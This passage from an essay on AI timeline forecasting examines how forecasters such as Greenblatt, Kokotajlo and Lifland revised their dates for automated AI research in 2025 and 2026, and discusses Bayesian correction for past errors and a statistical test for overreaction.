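The two records suggest that AI passes tests sooner than people expect and becomes useful later than they expect, though there are exceptions. Epoch AI considers a version of this from Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the pace that people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the clearest counterexample. The AI Digest respondents underestimated it by almost half, even though they were more bullish than most people. Most LEAP forecasters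 expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a forecast's subject from the effect of who made it. Most of the underestimates come from panels that answered questions set by someone else, while the famous overestimates come from executives who chose what to promise and needed investors and customers to believe them. To find out whether the subject matters, we would need to compare forecasts by the same people on different subjects.

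*AI 2027* made many predictions, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared those for 2025 with what happened. Progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, but the results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted for the leading company. METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than in a central version of AI Futures Project's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error.

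Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work, scored worst, at 17%, but it may not have grown more slowly than the scenario expected. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that what changed was mostly the forecasters' estimate of the starting level. They wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and they now think uplift in late 2025 was about what they had believed it was in early 2025.

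The scenario also correctly predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to find users in 2025. Observer reports that the web-browsing agents from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled, and that OpenAI's shopping feature did poorly in a trial with Walmart. Walmart had more success with an assistant inside its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

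So people don't consistently overestimate practical use. Their forecasts have been worst for things that depend on physical equipment or changing public attitudes, such as self-driving cars, carbon removal and concern about AI. They have underestimated quantities that were already growing several-fold a year, including revenue. This matters for timelines because an AI company can automate its own research without putting new machines on the roads or changing public opinion. But research also needs judgement, which few of the scored questions measure.

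### Correcting a forecast for past errors

The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to update a forecast by comparing it with what has happened so far. The forecaster writes down a detailed path to the milestone, waits, and measures how fast events are moving along it. She then moves the remaining dates earlier or later to match that pace.

*AI 2027* describes a takeoff in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take place between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at 70% to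 90% of its pace. Adjusting only for that pace, the takeoff would begin between March and October 2027.

The scenario described the path these forecasters thought most likely, but their median dates were later. A pace below 100% of the scenario's therefore didn't in itself show that they had been too optimistic. A forecaster should correct her median using the errors in her past medians.

A forecaster must also decide whether her errors grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose she expected AI to take two years to reach each of several scores, and it took one. She could subtract one year from each future forecast or halve each one. For a milestone she expects in six years, the first correction gives five years and the second gives three.

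Forecasts of different lengths can show which correction fits better. Todd expected FrontierMath scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI passed the first score at least a year early and had almost reached the second more than three years early. Both waits were about a quarter of what he had expected, or less, so his error on this benchmark grew with the length of the forecast. But one mathematics benchmark is too little evidence to justify dividing the expected wait for full automation of AI research by four.

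The record can also change how a forecaster interprets a disappointing result. Suppose a forecaster thinks her milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. She gives fast progress a one-in-three chance and slow progress a two-in-three chance, so her overall forecast is 40%.

She then reviews her old forecasts and finds that AI reached her predicted scores on three benchmarks a year earlier than she had forecast. She judges that such a record is twice as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. That makes the two hypotheses equally likely and raises her forecast to 50%. Next, a new agent scores below what she expects after this correction. She thinks a result that weak had a 20% chance under fast progress and a 60% chance under slow progress, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3.

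| What she takes into account | Chance that progress is fast | Milestone by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither her record nor the new result | 33% | 40% |
| Her record | 50% | 50% |
| Her record and the new result | 25% | 35% |
| The new result only | 14% | 29% |
| Her record twice and the new result | 40% | 44% |

The correct forecast is 35%. Without her record it would fall to 29%, but the weak result still lowers it. The last row shows a tempting mistake, which is to count the same three benchmarks twice. She has already raised her forecast because of her record, but she then also discounts the weak result because she thinks she is always too pessimistic. She ends up above her original 40% after bad news.

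Her record might instead show that she misreads stalls. Suppose her notes show that scores often stayed flat for a few months even in years when progress turned out to be fast. A weak result is then more likely under fast progress than she thought, say 35% instead of 20%. If she changes only this estimate, the new result lowers her forecast from 40% to 34%.

She can change both her starting odds and how she interprets periods of slow progress if the two changes correct different errors. But her forecasts may have been too late because she lowered her expectations after every slow period. In that case, changing how she interprets slow periods would also correct some of that error. To check, she can redo her old forecasts with the new likelihoods, then adjust her starting odds only for the error that remains.

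### How much weight a record deserves

In the example, the forecaster judged that her record was twice as likely under fast progress. That estimate has to account for how she obtained the record.

People build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail but that later models might plausibly pass. A test on which no model ever improves attracts little interest, so forecasters are mostly asked about benchmarks where progress was likely. This is a good reason not to apply the full correction from benchmark forecasts to forecasts about messy work, though it doesn't excuse the forecasters, who could look at the tests before they answered. The Millennium Prize problems are an exception, because mathematicians chose them long before anyone thought a language model might solve one. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the way the test was chosen can't explain that surprise.

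Someone's record on benchmark forecasts is also weak evidence of whether they are right about more distant milestones. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines and still expect scores to rise quickly if they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. Ege Erdil is an example, so high scores in 2026 are weaker evidence against him than against someone who expected AI to stall. In the 2022 tournament, there was also no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks.

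Errors on different questions often share a cause, so several misses may be little more evidence than one. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four was about 3 in 100,000. The AI experts' figures imply about 1 in 500, so the record would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on better language models. If a single cause decided all four, the chance of them all happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The record would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, but there are too few similar questions to estimate it.

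Forecasters may also have corrected their own errors already. Todd names two mistakes behind his early forecasts. He placed them halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case progress slowed again. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. If so, adjusting his newer forecasts for his older errors would overestimate the pace of progress.

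Correcting a forecast once isn't always enough. Cotra had already moved her forecast above the long-run trend in January 2026, but a month later she still thought it was much too low. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. A forecaster may find it useful to compare her current method with such a formula on the same questions, and correct only the difference that remains.

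The risk of counting the record twice is greatest just after a large revision. Many people shortened their timelines in November 2026, when METR reported from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that many of these changes look like people making up for updates they should have made months earlier. Someone who has just done that has already corrected for her record of late forecasts. If the next result falls short of her revised forecast, she should give it its full weight.

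## How forecasters revised their dates in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, most forecasters who published timelines moved their dates later, and in the first half of 2026 they moved them earlier. Several also changed their methods or milestones, so a later date didn't always mean they thought AI had slowed down. To judge whether they reacted sensibly, we need to know what each of them changed and why.

### Greenblatt: 25%, 15%, 26%

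Ryan Greenblatt's revisions are the easiest to follow because he kept answering nearly the same question, whether AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He put the chance at about 25% at the start of 2025 and lowered it to about 15% in August, just after GPT-5 came out.

In his August post for Redwood Research, he explained the lower figure by going through the steps required. AI would first have to complete month-long test tasks with 80% reliability, and he gave only about a 25% chance of that by the start of 2028, which would leave a year for the remaining steps. He expected going from such tests to fully automated research engineering to take well over a year alone, and going from there to fully automated research to take perhaps another 3 to 18 months. If full automation came before 2028, he thought it would probably need a large breakthrough beyond steady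 progress with known methods.

Progress was soon faster than he had assumed. He had expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would bring the 50% horizon to two weeks of work around the start of 2028. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, only 2.3 doublings short of two weeks of work. Even if horizons had doubled only every 170 days from then on, they would have reached two weeks by about April 2027.

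He had already revised his forecast by then. In early 2026 he told readers of Redwood Research that he had almost doubled his probability, to just under 30%. He had expected AI to progress more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought companies had used up some of the easy gains from reinforcement learning. He now expected 2026 to be faster, partly because companies were about to use much more computing power for training. He was also impressed by how well agents handled large software projects, though he still found their judgement poor.

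About 4 of the 15 points of Greenblatt's increase came from choosing an easier milestone. His 30% was for parity in AI research. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%.

Greenblatt's 26% was almost the same as the 25% he started 2025 with, but it covered a shorter period. A 25% chance over four years is about 7% a year, while a 26% chance over a little under three years is about 10% a year. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update noticed that Greenblatt's timelines now seemed shorter than at the start of 2025.

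### New models and new evidence at the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have recorded their median dates for TED-AI over time. Most of the entries below come from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification. In April 2026 they shortened their forecasts by a year and a half, so the entries for that month are their previous dates minus that amount.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons they gave |
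|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: AI needs extra time to get from passing benchmarks to doing real work. Lifland: their first models gave early dates for coding |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to their model, and evidence that AI was slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
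| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with their own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress on coding |

Only some of these reasons are evidence about how fast AI was improving. The difference matters most for the new model that the group released at the end of December 2025. With Lifland's settings, the old model had predicted a *superhuman coder* (a stricter milestone than the automated coder) in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years among these causes:

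| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other changes to the model's settings | About 0.4 years |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Companies' computing power and staff will grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Researchers need computing power for experiments | About 1 year |

Slow results on METR's tasks therefore account for about an eighth of the delay. That share may be too high, because the calculation leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's record on the 50% horizon. Most of the delay came from changes in how the group modelled research. The old model didn't account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. Correcting these mistakes was a good reason to change the forecast, but it wasn't evidence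 that AI progress had slowed in 2025.

Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, one version of it gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He made a similar allowance in December, when the new model gave late 2030 for the automated coder and he forecast mid-2032.

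The new model's dates still depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Kokotajlo found that if time horizons grew exponentially instead of superexponentially, his date for the automated coder would be five years later, in 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the date would be 2030. The person who built METR's simpler, eight-parameter model in February did so partly because the AI Futures Project's model, with 33 parameters, was so complex.

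In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the automated coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New evidence played a larger part this time. The group added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At a constant pace, that would shorten ten doublings by 15 months. But the group had also switched to METR's enlarged task set, on which time horizons had grown faster, and Kokotajlo had reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

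The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. If nobody at these companies thought they could build an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen, so the fact that some do is slight evidence that it will. The evidence is only slight because many other researchers expect it to take longer.

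In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the automated coder was now November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, only a few months after what his median had been in December.

Kokotajlo had become more confident partly because the group's three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. But he had guessed the settings for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results first. Halstead thought the combined model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

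The August forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive are newly conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it down. Some members of the group had already been assuming this, although its documents implied the opposite. Leaving out slowdowns makes late dates less likely, so we can't tell how much of the change since April came from new evidence. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. If there is no automated coder by 2030, the forecasters may have been wrong, or the pauses that began in 2026 may have caused the delay.

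### How the press reported the December model

Several newspapers took the December model to show that AI progress had been slow. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years to the group's "doom timeline" and explained it by quoting Kokotajlo's remark that events were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo wrote that in November, before the model came out.

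Most of Kokotajlo's change of mind came before the model's release. If we read a bare year as the middle of that year, as Lifland does, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and two years of that shift had happened by November. Early results from the model may have influenced him by then, as they did Lifland, but his August shift followed a conversation with Greenblatt.

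Part of the three-year delay came even earlier. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, that median had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Readers could have known this at the time, since Astral Codex Ten's blog post announcing the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

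Headlines such as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) made the revision sound even more reassuring by presenting it as good news about the pace of AI. Slower growth in time horizons had added only about seven months to the model's date, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that AI had fallen three years behind schedule in nine months.

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and that he thought events were behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project made their mistake more likely by not displaying its old medians prominently and by showing results with Lifland's settings by default on its website. Several reporters took those results for Kokotajlo's view. The group later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

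### Many forecasters moved together

Rob Wiblin's two reviews of the debate, recorded six months apart, show how quickly opinion changed. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), recorded on 29 January, he tried to explain why people had become more pessimistic. They had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get much better at tasks that are hard to check, such as organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. A senior employee at an AI company told him that this had ruled out one plausible route to very fast progress.

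Wiblin also thought that companies had gained a lot by giving reasoning models longer to think, and that they couldn't repeat this gain. The extra time seemed to account for more than two thirds of the models' improvement. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to give every question 10 or 100 minutes. Some agents already cost about as much per hour as a software engineer.

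Those were reasonable arguments for expecting slower progress in 2026, but Wiblin wasn't confident in them. Companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to scale up. His point about cost soon looked weaker too, since by his July review he was citing the estimate that AI costs 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks.

Opinion had reversed by the time 80,000 Hours (2026) published the January review as an article. It added an update to explain why many experts had suddenly begun predicting an imminent *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In July, Wiblin attributed much of this shift to the sudden improvement in coding agents.

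The median Metaculus forecast for strong general AI also moved back 28 months, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, even though Epoch's index showed that progress had sped up. The two could be consistent if forecasters had expected even faster progress or thought the benchmarks measured the wrong things.

If the forecasters assumed a constant hazard rate, a year passing without the milestone would account for 12 of the 28 months. By late July 2026, the median on Metaculus's list of questions was October 2032. That was still 15 months later than at the start of 2025, but the wait until the median date had fallen slightly, from six and a half years to a little over six.

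A group's median can also change because different people are answering. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) avoids this by following people who gave at least two dated forecasts for roughly similar milestones. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. Of those who changed their dates in 2025, all but Benjamin Todd moved them later. Everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

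That unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. People who keep the same date have less reason to publish a new forecast, and definitions varied, even between forecasts by the same person. The forecasters also influence one another, as Kokotajlo's conversation with Greenblatt shows. So when several forecasters change their minds together, their agreement may add little to the evidence that persuaded the first one.

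Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel remained far more cautious. In the institute's June 2026 report on the panel's updated timelines, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who gives that 80% chance and a conditional median of 2050 sees only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. Their overall median is therefore later than 2050, which is easy to miss when comparing that date with Metaculus's 2032.

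### Testing for overreaction

A forecaster who lowers a probability and soon raises it again may have overreacted, or may have received bad news followed by good news. In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test that can help distinguish these cases by comparing how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much her uncertainty falls.

For an event to which she gives probability *p*, the test measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when she is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when she gives a 50% chance. If she starts at *p*₀ and revises her probability until it reaches *p_T*, then a rational forecaster should on average satisfy

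$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

The left side is her expected *movement*, the sum of her squared changes, and the right side is the expected fall in her uncertainty. They are equal because a rational forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow. Suppose she gives probability *p* now and *q* next. Since *q* averages to *p*, the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), equals the same amount.

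A forecaster who overreacts to news tends to revise her forecast more than the news justifies. Greenblatt's forecast went from 25% to 15% to 26%, so its movement, the sum of the squared changes, was 0.10² + 0.11², or about 0.022. His uncertainty, p(1 − p), rose by about 0.005, from 0.1875 to 0.1924. He revised his forecast without becoming more certain, which at first looks like overreaction.

But the rule applies only on average, and a rational forecaster can easily follow this path. Suppose she starts at 25% and expects two pieces of news. The first is equally likely to raise or lower her probability by 10 points, and the second by 11 points.

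| Path | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% → 15% → 4% | 1 in 4 | 0.022 | 0.149 |
| 25% → 15% → 26% | 1 in 4 | 0.022 | −0.005 |
| 25% → 35% → 24% | 1 in 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 25% → 35% → 46% | 1 in 4 | 0.022 | −0.061 |
| Average | | 0.022 | 0.022 |

She passes the test exactly when her possible paths are averaged, although she doesn't pass it on any single path. A quarter of the time she follows Greenblatt's path without making any mistake. His record would look suspicious only if he kept revising his forecast like this. The question will be settled by the start of 2029, leaving him with no uncertainty, so someone who started at 25% should expect a total movement of about 0.19. If he kept switching between 15% and 26%, his movement would exceed that total after 16 switches.

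Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem if they all respond to the same models. Twenty people who were disappointed by GPT-5 and impressed by Opus 4.5 might revise their dates in similar ways, but they would all be reacting to the same two releases. A useful test would need many questions whose answers depend on different events, and probabilities for fixed dates, which the long record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians doesn't provide.

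A forecaster can also react too little. In July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt worried that he was still relying on "cached beliefs" and should already have lowered his chances of a very early date, because several models had been somewhat weaker than he would have expected if fast progress was coming. He predicted that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes, and wrote that more than 6 hours would be far above the trend.

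GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about a quarter of a doubling below his prediction. A miss that small can't have surprised him much, so most of the ten-point drop must have been a response to the rest of the year. He may have been slow to respond for seven months and then caught up all at once, which would look like overreaction to an outsider.

Augenblick and Rabin's test can in principle detect underreaction too, because when a forecaster takes in news too slowly, her forecasts move too little relative to the fall in her uncertainty. Someone who goes from 25% to 15% in five steps of two percentage points has a movement of only 0.002, while her uncertainty falls by 0.06. One such path proves nothing, but many of them across different questions would suggest that she was updating too slowly.

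### Making revisions easier to judge

Some of these forecasters made their changes much easier to check than others. Greenblatt's 26% was useful because he gave it alongside his new figure of 30% for parity. Without it, readers would have attributed the whole increase to new evidence. The AI Futures Project could likewise show the effect of its August condition by publishing each forecast with and without slowdowns.

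Kokotajlo set the best example of writing down expectations in advance when, in December 2025, he listed what would change his mind over the next year. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, and he would shorten his timelines if they instead kept their current pace or accelerated. He would also shorten them if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if it only doubled or grew less. In April 2026 he moved his dates earlier, and readers could see that METR's trend had kept up its fast pace, as his list required. By July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was already more than three times its level at the end of 2025.

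In the same post, Kokotajlo said he had private information that made him expect to shorten his timelines somewhat in his next revision. He kept his median the same but raised the probability of both very early and very late dates. A careful forecaster would already have included the average effect of what she expected to learn, but outsiders couldn't tell whether he had.

A forecaster's new date is more useful with the reasons for moving it earlier and later, because these can offset each other and make it look as if the forecaster learned nothing. In a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reader said the forecasters' disagreements with their past selves would be more interesting than the changed forecasts. The reader's own median had stayed at around 2032 or 2033 throughout 2025, though it might have moved a year earlier. The reader thought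 some routes to general AI in 2026 or 2027 had become more likely because of AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while others had become less likely because models' abilities were so uneven.

Lifland replied that his reasons were already in the post. But he wrote in his record that he had forgotten exactly why he made two large changes in 2024, which together moved his median from 2050 to 2035, and he offered only guesses.

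A regular review schedule makes it harder for forecasters to revise only after an exciting or disappointing result. In April the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but other work delayed the second-quarter update until August.

Revising a forecast too often adds noise, because people's stated probabilities vary even when they have learned nothing. In the discussion of the April update, Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both the automated coder and TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster's stated probability varies randomly by about five percentage points around what she really thinks. Each revision then adds about 0.005 to her movement, the sum of her squared changes. This noise adds only 0.02 a year if she publishes a new number every quarter, but 0.26 if she publishes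 one every week, which is more than someone who starts at 25% should expect from all the news before the question resolves.
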